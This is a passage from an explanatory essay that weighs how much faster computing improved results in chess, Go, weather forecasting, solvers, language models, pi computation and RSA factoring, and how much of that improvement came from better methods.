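Kurzweil answered that implants already take over some functions of the nervous system, so engineers might replace a brain piece by piece without its owner losing consciousness. Searle agreed that an artificial brain could be conscious if it reproduced whatever in the brain causes consciousness. But he thought that Kurzweil, by arguing this way, had abandoned his main claim, that the right computation is enough by itself for consciousness. If Searle is correct, growth in computing power has no bearing on understanding, so it makes no sense to ask whether the two grow in proportion.

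Searle distinguishes intelligence as a property of a mind from intelligence as a description that people apply to useful machines. In the second sense, he accepts calling a chess computer more intelligent than Kasparov because it gets better results. He calls this a metaphor, but the results are real. Someone can count a program's wins or measure the error in a temperature forecast without deciding whether the computer understands chess or weather.

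The same approach answers most of Kelly's objection, since chess can be rated without assuming that it has anything in common with weather forecasting. Vaintrob recommends something similar for AI models, preferring specific abilities and milestones to a single overall number. However, results for different tasks can't be added together. A hundred Elo points and one degree less error in a temperature forecast are both improvements, but there is no way to convert one into the other, so there is no total that could have grown a trillionfold.

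## What did more computing power buy in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration?

In all five fields, performance improved by a roughly fixed amount for each tenfold increase in computing power. Thompson and colleagues compared records of computing power and performance in each field. They found that a tenfold increase went with a gain of about 240 Elo points in chess and Go, and with a drop of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts. Their data show a correlation, but it is harder to establish how much of the improvement the computing caused. Some of the best independent evidence comes from chess programs that play against slower copies of themselves.

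### The five records

For each field, Thompson and colleagues recorded how much computing power past programs or forecasts used and how well they performed. They then fitted a log-linear relation to each field's data. The slope is the change in performance associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Data | Change per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
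| Chess | Elo rating | 31 programs | +242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 programs | +246 points |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecasts | 1972–2017 | −⅓ °F |
| Protein folding | Accuracy of predicted shapes | 5 observations | +6.7 points |
| Oil exploration | BP's drilling success rate, detrended | One company | +43 percentage points |

Computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, depending on the field.

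Araujo (2021), the thesis of one member of the team, describes how an earlier version of the chess and Go data was compiled. The chess data run from 1957 to 2019, starting with Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704, which could play a full game at about the level of a novice. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ratings come from the World Computer Chess Championship, because people could no longer compete seriously with the programs.

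The measure of computing power in chess is the number of positions a program examines per second. Araujo had this figure for 35 programs and estimated it for eight more, from either the processor's MIPS rating or the number of moves the program looked ahead. Both the measure and the estimates depend on software as well as hardware. A program that judges each position more carefully examines fewer per second on the same machine, and a program may look further ahead because it is better at skipping bad moves.

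Most of the Go records give ranks and handicaps instead of Elo ratings. A handicap is the number of extra stones the weaker player puts on the board at the start, and each stone makes up for about one rank. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the main source for the Go data, gives an example from 1997, when a program with an 11-stone handicap won two of its three games against trainee professionals. If such opponents count as 6-dan, the top amateur rank in this system, the program was 11 ranks lower, at 6-kyu, an intermediate amateur rank.

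Araujo converted these ranks into European Go Federation ratings, where a professional of the highest rank is rated 2940. For stronger programs he used their developers' figures, up to 5185 for AlphaGo Zero. The Go scale combines two kinds of rating, neither of which is the same as a chess rating, so the close match between 242 points in chess and 246 in Go is probably a coincidence.

The measure of computing in Go is the theoretical speed of all the processors in the machine. It leaves out training time, so it misses a large part of the computing behind AlphaGo Zero. By Araujo's rough count, AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power to beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 as Deep Blue did to beat Kasparov at chess.

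The slopes for both games seem to depend little on the choice of programs. Araujo found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power across 43 chess programs, and 244 points across 109 Go programs. The later paper found almost the same slopes with fewer programs.

The figures for protein folding (working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks) and oil are much less reliable. With only five observations, the 95% margin of error on the fitted line's slope is 3.2 times its standard error, instead of the usual two, and one unusually good program could shift the result a great deal. Any two quantities that rose steadily over the same period would also appear closely related.

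Oil companies use computers to turn the echoes of sound waves sent into the ground into images of the rock below, and better images should mean fewer dry wells. But a gain of 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in computing power can't be a general rule, because a company that found oil in half of its wells could gain that much only once before it came close to 100%. The figure also comes from data with the long-term trend removed, so it describes departures from the trend and not the long-run rise. Some correction of this kind makes sense, because companies tend to drill the most promising sites first, which can hide an improvement in their methods. Even so, the result comes from a single company, whose success also depends on where it chooses to drill.

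### A trillionfold increase in weather computing

Weather forecasting is the clearest example of what a very large increase in computing power can achieve. According to Thompson and colleagues, the computing power used for forecasts grew almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8°F to 3.0°F (3.2°C to 1.7°C).

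Several of the twelve tenfold steps in a trillion came before 1972, so the 2.8-degree improvement shouldn't be divided by all twelve. In one place, Thompson and colleagues give a growth rate of 51.3% a year, which comes to about 120-million-fold, or 8.1 tenfold steps, over the 45 years from 1972. At a third of a degree per step, the predicted fall is 2.7 degrees, very close to the actual 2.8.

The relation can't continue indefinitely. At a third of a degree per step, nine more steps would remove the error completely, which is impossible when forecasters start from incomplete observations of the atmosphere. Another way to describe the same improvement is that each step cut the error by about 8%. The two descriptions agree about the start and end of the record but give very different forecasts. Halving the error again, to 1.5 degrees, would take about 30,000 times as much computing if each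 step removed a third of a degree, and about 300 million times as much if each step removed 8%. (Both ignore any change in methods, such as the AI weather models that appeared after 2017.)

Forecasters often measure progress by how far ahead they can predict with a given accuracy. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet, 2015) puts the gain at about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. At 51.3% a year, computing power grows about 60-fold in a decade, so each extra day of forecast has come with about that much more computing. Better satellites and a better understanding of the atmosphere also contributed.

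The growth figures in the paper don't all agree. The text gives 48.2% a year instead of 51.3%, which comes to only a 26-billion-fold increase over the 61 years from 1956 to 2017. A rate of 51.3% gives about 93-billion-fold, and a trillion-fold increase would require 57%. Part of the gap may be harmless, since the growth rate of a fitted line can differ from the growth between the first and last machines. But to turn 26 billion into a trillion, the first machine would need about one-sixth of the computing power the line predicts for its year, and the last about six times as much as the line predicts.

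The Go data have a larger discrepancy of the same kind. Araujo says that computing power grew about a hundred-billion-fold after 1990 and that it doubled every year, but doubling every year from 1990 to 2018 gives only about a 270-million-fold increase.

These discrepancies don't necessarily affect the slopes, because a regression uses each machine's figure rather than the total. But they make the totals an unreliable measure of exactly how much computing a given improvement took. No corrected text seems to have appeared. In a reworded abstract in an MIT listing from January 2023, Thompson and colleagues no longer mention the range of 49% to 94%. They also describe the need for exponential growth in computing as agreeing with economic theory, whereas in the 2022 abstract they contrast it with what the theory usually assumes.

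### How much of the improvement did computing cause?

Methods improved as computers got faster, and a regression on computing alone can't separate the two effects. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing adds 150 Elo points to a chess program, and better methods add another 92 in the time computing takes to grow tenfold. The regression will then give 242 points per tenfold increase and fit the data very well, although computing produced only 62% of the gain.

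In Go, computing power and the amount of skilled work going into the programs grew together. A few amateurs wrote the early programs, but from about 1990 more and more programmers worked on them full time. The Go site lists both better programs and Moore's law as reasons for the rise in playing strength.

The range of 49% to 94% measures how closely the observations follow the fitted regression line. MIT News and the 2022 abstract described it as the share of improvements that computing power can explain, but the percentages would be high even if better methods had caused most of the progress, as long as those methods arrived at a steady pace.

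According to Araujo, computer chess ratings rose by 2,747 points, from 800 to 3,547, while computing power grew by a factor of a hundred million. Ratings rose by 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, so eight such increases account for 1,936 points, or about 70% of the rise, although computing power explains 88% of the variation in his data. Computing alone probably contributed less than 70%, because the 242 points may include the effect of better methods.

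Araujo acknowledges part of this problem in a footnote, where he says that the contribution of computing includes other improvements that depend on it, such as an inefficient method that works well once a fast enough computer exists. This is reasonable, since nobody benefits from a method that no computer can run. But it means he is estimating what would have happened without faster computers, not what faster computers would have achieved with the old methods.

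Thompson and colleagues also ran a stricter test, comparing changes in computing power with changes in performance rather than their levels. This removes much of the correlation that appears between any two rising trends. The results were weaker, and among the weather forecasts only the three-day ones still showed a statistically significant effect. Computing power may still matter for longer forecasts. Weather services buy new computers only every few years, and the weather is harder to predict in some years than in others, so a real effect could easily get lost in the annual changes.

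They base their case for causality on experiments in each field, not on the regressions. For example, the American weather agency NOAA tests a more demanding forecast on its existing computer by letting it run longer than a daily forecast could. If the forecast is better, NOAA cites the result in its case for buying a faster machine. This is good evidence because the amount of computing changes while the state of meteorology stays the same. But each test covers only one increase in computing power. To find out how much of the improvement since 1972 came from computing, researchers would need to add up the results of many such tests over 45 years.

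The evidence from Go is similar. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* points out that changing only the hardware moved AlphaGo across a very large range of playing strength.

Araujo also argues that organisations would hardly have paid millions of dollars for faster computers if they did not believe that computing improved their results. This is fairly convincing for weather services and oil companies, which can check whether their forecasts and wells improve, but less so for chess, where publicity was often the motive.

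### Playing a program against itself

The effect of computing power is much easier to isolate in chess than in most fields. A tester can run two copies of the same program and give one more time, a faster processor or a deeper search. Any difference in strength then comes from the extra computing, because the methods are identical.

In 1982, Ken Thompson played copies of Belle, then the world computer chess champion, against each other. He limited each copy to looking a fixed number of plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player). Each extra ply added about 246 Elo points, with no sign that the gain was shrinking. Heinz (2000) collected the later tests in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* and added his own with the commercial program Fritz 6.

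| Year | Program | Advantage of the stronger copy | Average Elo gain | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | One ply | 246 | 20 |
| 1983 | Belle | One ply | 217 | 20 |
| 1988 | TechMate | Twice the time | 156 | 32 or more |
| 1990 | Hitech | One ply | 195 | 16 |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | Twice the speed | 109 | 50 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | One ply | 228 | 20 |
| 1997 | The Turk | One ply | 200 | 80 |
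| 2000 | Fritz 6 | One ply | 169 falling to 84 | 1,050–3,000 |

The amount of computing needed to search one more ply varies. If each ply took about six times as much as the last, a common rule of thumb for older programs, then 200 points per ply would be about 260 points per tenfold increase in computing. That is close to the 242 in the historical data and not far from the 200 that, according to Araujo, the Deep Blue team expected when it planned its hardware. Zugzwang's 109 points per doubling would be higher, at about 360 per tenfold increase. Heinz notes that nobody had settled how rating differences in self-play compare with differences against other opponents, so these figures may not carry over to ordinary tournaments.

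Most of the early tests also had too few games. Heinz calculates the standard error of a score *w* over *n* games as

√(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*).

The standard error of a 75% score over 20 games is nearly 10 percentage points. The true score could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, a lead of about 40 to 480 Elo points. Thompson's gains could therefore have declined a lot even though they appeared constant. Heinz estimated that detecting such a decline would take at least 1,000 games per match.

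Heinz's own experiment had 14,650 games between copies of Fritz 6 that differed in search depth by one ply. Looking seven plies ahead instead of six gave a score of 72.5%, or a gain of 169 Elo points, while looking twelve ahead instead of eleven gave 61.9%, or 84 points. The decline was statistically significant, though Heinz could not say precisely how fast the gains were shrinking. The stronger copy lost about 11% of its games at all depths, but as depth increased it won less often and drew more often.

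In a later test, from a collection of computer chess articles called *Experiments*, one copy of Stockfish 9 had twice as much time as the other. The first column below shows the shorter time allowed for 40 moves. The last column is calculated from the scores and draws.

| Time for 40 moves | Games | Elo gain from doubling | Draws | Wins for each loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1,000 | 109 | 55% | 5.1 |
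| 30 seconds | 1,000 | 94 | 59% | 4.5 |
| 1 minute | 500 | 83 | 61% | 4.0 |
| 2 minutes | 500 | 66 | 63% | 3.1 |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 46 | 65% | 2.3 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 52 | 61% | 2.3 |
| 20 minutes | 100 | 45 | 67% | 2.3 |

The gain from a doubling falls by more than half as the time available grows 80-fold. It seems to level off after five minutes, but the last two rows are too uncertain to confirm this, because the margin of error with 100 games is about 40 points in either direction. The historical gain of 242 points per tenfold increase equals 73 per doubling, which is in the middle of the table.

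Other estimates also suggest that the gain from doubling a program's speed has shrunk. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) puts it at about 50 points ten years earlier and closer to 30 by 2014. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports a gain of only 14 points when one copy of Stockfish had 90 seconds for 40 moves and the other had 45. Chess programmers usually quote 70. That test had only 100 games, so the true gain could have been several times larger. The same paper's tests found much larger gains at very low levels of computing.

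Ratings kept rising along a nearly straight line as computers sped up. If a single program gains less and less from faster hardware, they should have flattened, so newer programs probably made up the difference. This again suggests that the historical slope of 242 points reflects better programs as well as faster hardware.

### Do draws explain the shrinking gains?

Draws make the Elo gain look smaller because they pull the score towards 50%, and they become much more common as programs improve. *Experiments* reports that 29% of 1.9 million computer games played at four minutes per 40 moves were draws. In the group rated 3400, the highest listed, the share was 67%. Programs rated 3300 drew 65% of their games, and 75% when they had ten times as long to think.

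One way to check is to leave out draws and compare only wins and losses. Adam Hair did this for the program Gaviota and reported that the gain per doubling of processor time then declined much less, in a discussion among chess programmers titled *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*

The same check on the Fritz and Stockfish results suggests that draws explain only part of why the stronger copy's advantage shrinks as both copies search more deeply. A copy of Fritz looking seven plies ahead won 5.6 games for each loss against a copy looking six ahead, but a copy looking twelve ahead won only three for each loss against one looking eleven ahead. In Elo points, the gain from the extra ply fell by 37%, compared with 50% when draws are counted. For Stockfish 9, the gain fell by 49% between the fastest and slowest settings without draws, and by 59% with them.

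For the strongest chess engines, further doublings of computing power may eventually add nothing. In *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos extrapolated from results for the engine Komodo and concluded that at a rating of about 3700 to 3800 it would draw every game against itself, however much extra time one copy had. He later withdrew some of his more general claims about how ratings, draws and gains per doubling are related. Another forum member, Uri Blass, wrote in March 2026 that doubling the speed had once added about 70 rating points but now added almost nothing for the best engines (quoted by chrisw, 2026, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*). That may be true of games from the normal starting position, where the best engines mostly draw, but Blass gave no measurements.

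## How much of the progress came from better methods?

Better methods contributed about as much as faster computers in the few fields where researchers have measured the two separately. For language models, the estimates are compatible with better methods accounting for anywhere from none of the progress to about 70% of it.

Regressions on historical records, like those for chess and weather, can't separate the effects of better software and better hardware. A cleaner test is to run old programs on a new computer and new programs on an old one.

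### Old and new logic solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran this test on the satisfiability problem (SAT) in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver takes a logical formula built from statements that can each be true or false, and checks whether any combination of true and false makes the whole formula true.

The experiment tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon machine from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems at least one solver in each group of three finished.

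| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers of 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers of 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

Twenty years of better software and twenty years of better hardware produced exactly equal gains when the solvers were compared as a group. Individually, the new solvers on the old computer did slightly better, solving 77 to 106 problems each, compared with 71 to 93 for the old solvers on the new computer.

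New software alone adds 37 solved problems, and so does new hardware alone. Together they add 111, so a third of the gain appears only when new software runs on new hardware. MapleSat19, which won a major SAT competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect that heavy tuning for modern hardware played a part. Grasp, from 1996, barely improved on the new computer, going from 73 problems to 76.

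The tie depends partly on the choice of problems. Fichte and colleagues left out the enormous problems in recent competitions because they wanted ones that the old solvers and the old computer had some chance of solving.

### Planning problems

Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops, when all the costs and limits are simple sums. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities, such as the number of factories to open, must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. A solver usually ignores this requirement at first, then splits the problem into cases (two factories or fewer, three or more) and works through a growing tree of them.

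The table gives three estimates, from two studies, of how much faster solvers have become. The last column compares the gains on a logarithmic scale.

| Problem | Period | Faster hardware | Better methods | Share from methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 1,600× | 3,300× | 52% |
| Linear (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 20× | 9× | 42% |
| Mixed-integer (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 20× | 50× | 57% |

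The earlier figures come from Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). He calls the gain from algorithms "far in excess" of the gain from machines, but over 16 years the two factors work out to gains of 66% and 59% a year, which is not a large difference. Individual problems can gain far more than the average. Gurobi Optimization (2015), a company that sells solvers, describes a production plan with 401,640 constraints that took 29.8 days to solve with 1988 software and 59.1 seconds with 2003 software, on the same Pentium 4. The 2003 software still used the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig proposed in the 1940s.

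For mixed-integer problems, Bixby ran 1,892 models through twelve releases of the solver CPLEX on identical machines. He multiplied the speedups between successive releases and got a factor of more than 29,000. Lodi compared the first and last of those releases directly and got a factor of 68. The time limit probably explains much of the gap. Both tests stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, and in Lodi's test the oldest release finished only 15% of the models, so the true speedup for most models is unknown. Bixby's comparison of successive releases partly avoids this problem, but each step uses a different selection of models, and neither factor describes a typical problem.

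Solver companies also have an interest in reporting large gains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point about a 21-year record of progress for which Gurobi's chief executive provided both the benchmark and the analysis. Bixby worked for Gurobi too.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) report the later figures in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They took the fastest result from any leading solver of each period, and measured the effect of hardware separately by running unchanged programs on an 870 MHz Pentium III and a modern desktop. The hardware gain of 20 is small because those programs could use only one core. The new solvers could use all eight of the desktop's cores, so the gain of 50 includes some benefit from parallel hardware that the old software could not use.

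The 50-fold gain also leaves out the problems that the old solvers failed to solve. In one standard collection, no old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems within a day on the modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues show that including such failures could produce a 37-fold or an 8,125-fold speed-up, depending on the time limit and the penalty for not finishing, so they report the failures separately.

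The largest gains came from avoiding a search through many cases. On one problem, the old solver and computer examined 28,354 cases in 32 hours, while the new solver and computer examined one case in 2.67 seconds. On another, the new solver still had to examine 192,719 cases, and the new solver and computer together were only 57 times faster than the old pair.

### Stockfish on a computer from 1994

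The best-known test in chess looks at how well new software plays on old hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how slow a computer running a modern program could be and still match Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue in 1997. He played Stockfish 8 against older programs and slower versions of itself. To imitate a slower computer, he limited the number of positions it could search, then converted those limits into MIPS.

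The chess program Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994 (70 MIPS). Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, or 44,000 times as much, but that ratio overstates the gain from better methods because his figure counts what a general-purpose computer would need to imitate Deep Blue's special chess chips. Hippke puts the gain at two to three orders of magnitude, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. One reader of his graph saw only about one and a half orders of magnitude between Stockfish and the programs of around 2000.

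Hippke did not run Stockfish on a real 486. He gave it a gigabyte of memory, which almost no computer had in 1994, and he later noted that old processors search only about half as many positions per MIPS as new ones. He equates that error with about 18 months of hardware progress. Stockfish might therefore have needed a desktop from 1995 or 1996, still before Deep Blue's victory.

The advantage of modern software shrinks on even older machines. A computer from the 386 era can examine so few positions that no method helps much. Programs that evaluate positions with a neural network also play worse on slow hardware. On a 200 MHz Pentium, Leela Chess Zero played at a rating of about 3000, a level that Stockfish reached with half the computing power.

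### Surveys of many algorithms

These tests cover only a few fields, and people are more likely to study fields where progress has been fast. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected a wider range of records for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California.

| Field | Rate of progress | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT competitions | 5–15% a year | None, since the hardware was fixed |
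| Chess | 50 Elo points a year | About half |
| Go | One handicap stone a year | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Mixed-integer programming | Speed doubled each year | None, since the hardware was fixed |
| Machine learning | Steeply shrinking gains in accuracy | Not separated |

Grace concludes that better algorithms produced gains 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. For chess, this differs greatly from the regression by Thompson and colleagues, which leaves only 12% of the variation to factors other than computing power.

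Grace trusts competitions more than comparisons made afterwards. Surveys of SAT that chose their problems in hindsight showed much faster progress than the competitions did. Fichte et al. and Koch et al. also chose theirs in hindsight, so their estimates may be somewhat high.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid a biased selection of algorithms by reviewing 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They found 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. Around half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because an early method needed exponentially more steps as the problem grew and a later one did not.

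They measured progress by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. If an old method takes about *n*² steps and a new one takes *n* log₂ *n*, the new method is faster by a factor of

*n*² / (*n* log₂ *n*) = *n* / log₂ *n*.

The speedup is about 100-fold when *n* is a thousand, 50,000-fold when it is a million and 33-million-fold when it is a billion. The same discovery therefore helps far more with large problems, as the survey's results confirm.

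| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

Counting steps in this way can miss practical progress. Cutting the time to solve the production plan from 29.8 days to 59.1 seconds would count as no improvement, because the solver still used the simplex algorithm. By contrast, in 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published a method for linear programming whose number of steps grows much more slowly in the worst case. This was a major theoretical advance, but Bixby reports that people quickly gave up using it for actual computation. Programs for problems in the half of families that showed no improvement may therefore still have become faster.

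### Language models

Sherry and Thompson considered only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes neural networks. For neural networks, researchers estimate how much less computing power is needed each year to train a model to the same result.

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted a standard set of texts. They estimated that the computing needed for a given quality of prediction fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper with Ho as first author, combined many tests into a single scale of ability and put the rate at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The same month, MIRI estimated that the computing needed to match what an earlier model could already do fell 16- to 60-fold a year.

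These rates produce very different totals when compounded. Over three years, threefold a year becomes 27-fold, sixfold becomes 216-fold, and MIRI's range becomes 4,096-fold to 216,000-fold.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A developer catching up to a stronger model knows that the goal is reachable and can often train on that model's answers. The first developer to get there has neither advantage. Test scores also reflect better training data and extra training on particular skills, which may do little to improve predictions of ordinary text. The rate of catching up is useful for judging how soon a capability will become cheap, but it probably overstates how fast better methods improve the most capable models.

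Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year. If better methods added a threefold gain each year, they would account for 41% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, and a sixfold gain would account for 53%. Across the full range of yearly factors, from 1 (no gain) to 50, the share runs from zero to 71%.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each improved training efficiency. These results, combined with estimates from other papers, explained a gain of less than 100-fold, whereas earlier work implied that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

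Most of the missing gain came from the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers. At small scale a transformer has only a modest advantage, but its results improve faster as computing grows. Suppose the errors of the old design fall as *C*^−*a* and those of the new design as *C*^−*b*, with *b* larger than *a* and both designs equally good at *C* = 1. To match a new model trained with computing *C*, the old design needs *C*^(*b*/*a*), which is more by a factor of

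*C*^(*b*/*a* − 1).

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 25% larger than *a*. The new design then saves a factor of 10 when *C* is 10,000 and a factor of 100 when *C* is 100 million, without any further invention. By allowing for this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

Efficiency gains therefore depend on the scale of training. They have been much smaller for small models than the headline rate, and part of the apparent progress in methods at the frontier comes from a single idea, the 2017 transformer, which became more valuable as training runs grew.

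### AI weather models

In weather forecasting, a new method has changed how much computing an accurate forecast requires. Conventional models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics for each cell in short time steps. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running AIFS, a neural network trained on past weather to predict how the atmosphere will develop, as an operational system. ECMWF says AIFS is up to 20% more accurate than its physics-based model on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

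The comparison also has to include the computing used for training. ECMWF's developers reported in 2024 that training AIFS took about a week on 64 graphics processors, and that a ten-day forecast then took about two and a half minutes on one of them. Training therefore used as much processor time as about 258,000 forecasts. If a physics-based forecast uses as much computing as 1,000 AIFS forecasts, the training equals about 258 physics-based ones, or roughly two months of operation at four a day. This leaves out failed experiments, which could easily multiply the computing used, but the saving would still be large after a few years.

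AIFS depends even more on physics-based forecasting for its data. It was trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of the world's weather. ECMWF produced ERA5 by combining old observations with its physics-based model, which fills in the places and times that nobody measured. Each new AIFS forecast also starts from an estimate of the current weather that the physics-based system produces. The new method needs very little computing to produce the forecast itself, but it still depends on the supercomputers that did the earlier steps.

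### Why the two can't be fully separated

Hardware limits which methods people can use. In the 1960s, a mixed-integer solver for the IBM 7094 had only magnetic tape for storage, so it had to follow each branch of its search tree to the bottom before turning back, whether or not the branch looked promising. Bixby writes that the next generation of machines let people try ideas that had been unworkable.

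Computers also help people find new methods. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Robin Hanson suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on slow machines. This would explain why hardware and algorithms so often improve by about the same amount. MIT FutureTech takes a similar view of AI. If Hanson is right, algorithms running on a single processor should have improved more slowly after the mid-2000s, when single processors stopped getting much faster.

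Evidence from mathematical programming only partly supports this prediction. In 2012 Bixby saw essentially no improvement since 2004 in the standard algorithms for linear programming, which roughly matches the predicted date. But mixed-integer solvers kept improving. Their largest single gain, more than tenfold in 1998, came mainly from existing theory rather than new hardware or new ideas. CPLEX's developers went through some thirty years of published work that commercial solvers had not used, and put as much of it as they could into one release.

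The computer scientist Rich Sutton argues in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the methods worth developing are those that can use more computing power. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computing, mainly search and learning, eventually did better. Hippke summarises the essay as claiming that computing contributes gains of orders of magnitude and clever algorithms a factor of two or less. Sutton gives no such figures, and he doesn't claim that methods are unimportant.

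The transformer fits Sutton's account well, since most of its advantage appears only with a lot of computing. Mixed-integer programming fits it badly, because many of the improvements there are specialised techniques that exploit the structure of particular kinds of problem, the sort of human cleverness that Sutton expects to lose. Yet solvers using those techniques took minutes to solve problems that the old solvers could not finish in a day on the same computer.

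## Why does the same increase help some problems far more than others?

A trillionfold increase in computing power lets a machine solve much larger problems only if the computation required grows slowly enough with the problem's size, *n*, such as the number of digits in a calculation or cities on a delivery route. The table assumes a computer that could just solve a problem of size 100 before the increase.

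| Cost grows with | Cost of going from 100 to 200 | Largest *n* after a trillionfold increase | Gain in *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 2× | 100 trillion | A trillion times larger |
| *n*² | 4× | 100 million | A million times larger |
| *n*³ | 8× | 1 million | Ten thousand times larger |
| 2^*n* | 10^30× | 140 | 40 more units |

If the computing a problem needs grows as *n*^*k*, where *n* is its size, then *F* times as much computing multiplies the largest feasible *n* by *F*^(1/*k*), which is a power law. If each extra unit of *n* multiplies the computing needed by *b*, the same increase adds log *F* / log *b* units to it regardless of its starting value, which is a log-linear relation.

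LINPACK falls in the third row. LineShine solves equations about 20 billion times as fast as the Cray-1, but in the time the Cray-1 took to solve a system of 1,000 equations, LineShine could solve a system of at most about 2.7 million.

### Digits of pi

The number of known digits of pi has grown almost as fast as computing power because newer methods need only slightly more than twice the work to double the number of digits. In 1961 Daniel Shanks and John Wrench computed 100,265 digits in under nine hours on an IBM 7090 by adding up long series of ever smaller fractions. With their method, doubling the digits took about four times the work, because it required about twice as many fractions, each calculated to twice as many places.

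StorageReview, a publication that tests data-centre hardware, computed 314 trillion digits of pi on a single server between 31 July and 18 November 2025. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) confirmed the record in June 2026. The program used fast methods for multiplying very large numbers and a formula by David and Gregory Chudnovsky in which each term adds about 14 digits. The Aperiodical gives the running time for *n* digits as proportional to *n*(log *n*)³.

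The 2025 record for computing digits of pi has 3.1 billion times as many digits as the 1961 record. If both were computed with the Chudnovsky method, the 2025 record would take about 76 billion times as much work. With a method whose work grows as the square of the number of digits, it would take about 10^19 times as much, and a trillionfold increase in computing power since 1961 would have been enough for only 100 billion digits.

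Storage was a bigger constraint on the 2025 run than arithmetic, by StorageReview's own account. The program needed 1.6 petabytes of disk space at its peak, and it read and wrote 275 petabytes over the whole run. The previous record of 300 trillion digits had taken about 225 days, including roughly 50 days of downtime. The new run took 110 days without interruption, on a machine that could move data more than twice as fast as the one StorageReview had used for its own earlier record.

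### Factoring RSA numbers

Progress looks very different in factoring, where the record has grown from 100 digits to 270 in 35 years. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to make a larger one. In 1991 its inventors' company began publishing such products as challenges, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

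The simplest way to factor a number is to try every possible divisor up to its square root. Adding two digits to the number means ten times as many divisors to try, so with a trillion times as much computing power, this method can factor numbers only 24 digits longer.

Better methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number. To factor 91, for example, note that 10² = 100 leaves a remainder of 9, which is 3². The factors are then 10 − 3 = 7 and 10 + 3 = 13. For large numbers, the program has to piece together such a pair from billions of partial results, which it finds by a process called sieving. The best published method for numbers of record size is the number field sieve. The cost of factoring a number *N* with it grows roughly as

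exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

This rises faster than any fixed power of the number of digits, but more slowly than 2^*n*. The last column below applies the formula to some of the records. The dates from 2005 to 2020 come from LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept by a French computing laboratory. (The number in a challenge's name sometimes counts decimal digits and sometimes bits.)

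| Date | Challenge | Digits | Bits | Work compared with RSA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | RSA-100 | 100 | 330 | 1 |
| May 2005 | RSA-200 | 200 | 663 | 640,000 |
| December 2009 | RSA-768 | 232 | 768 | 18 million |
| February 2020 | RSA-250 | 250 | 829 | 110 million |
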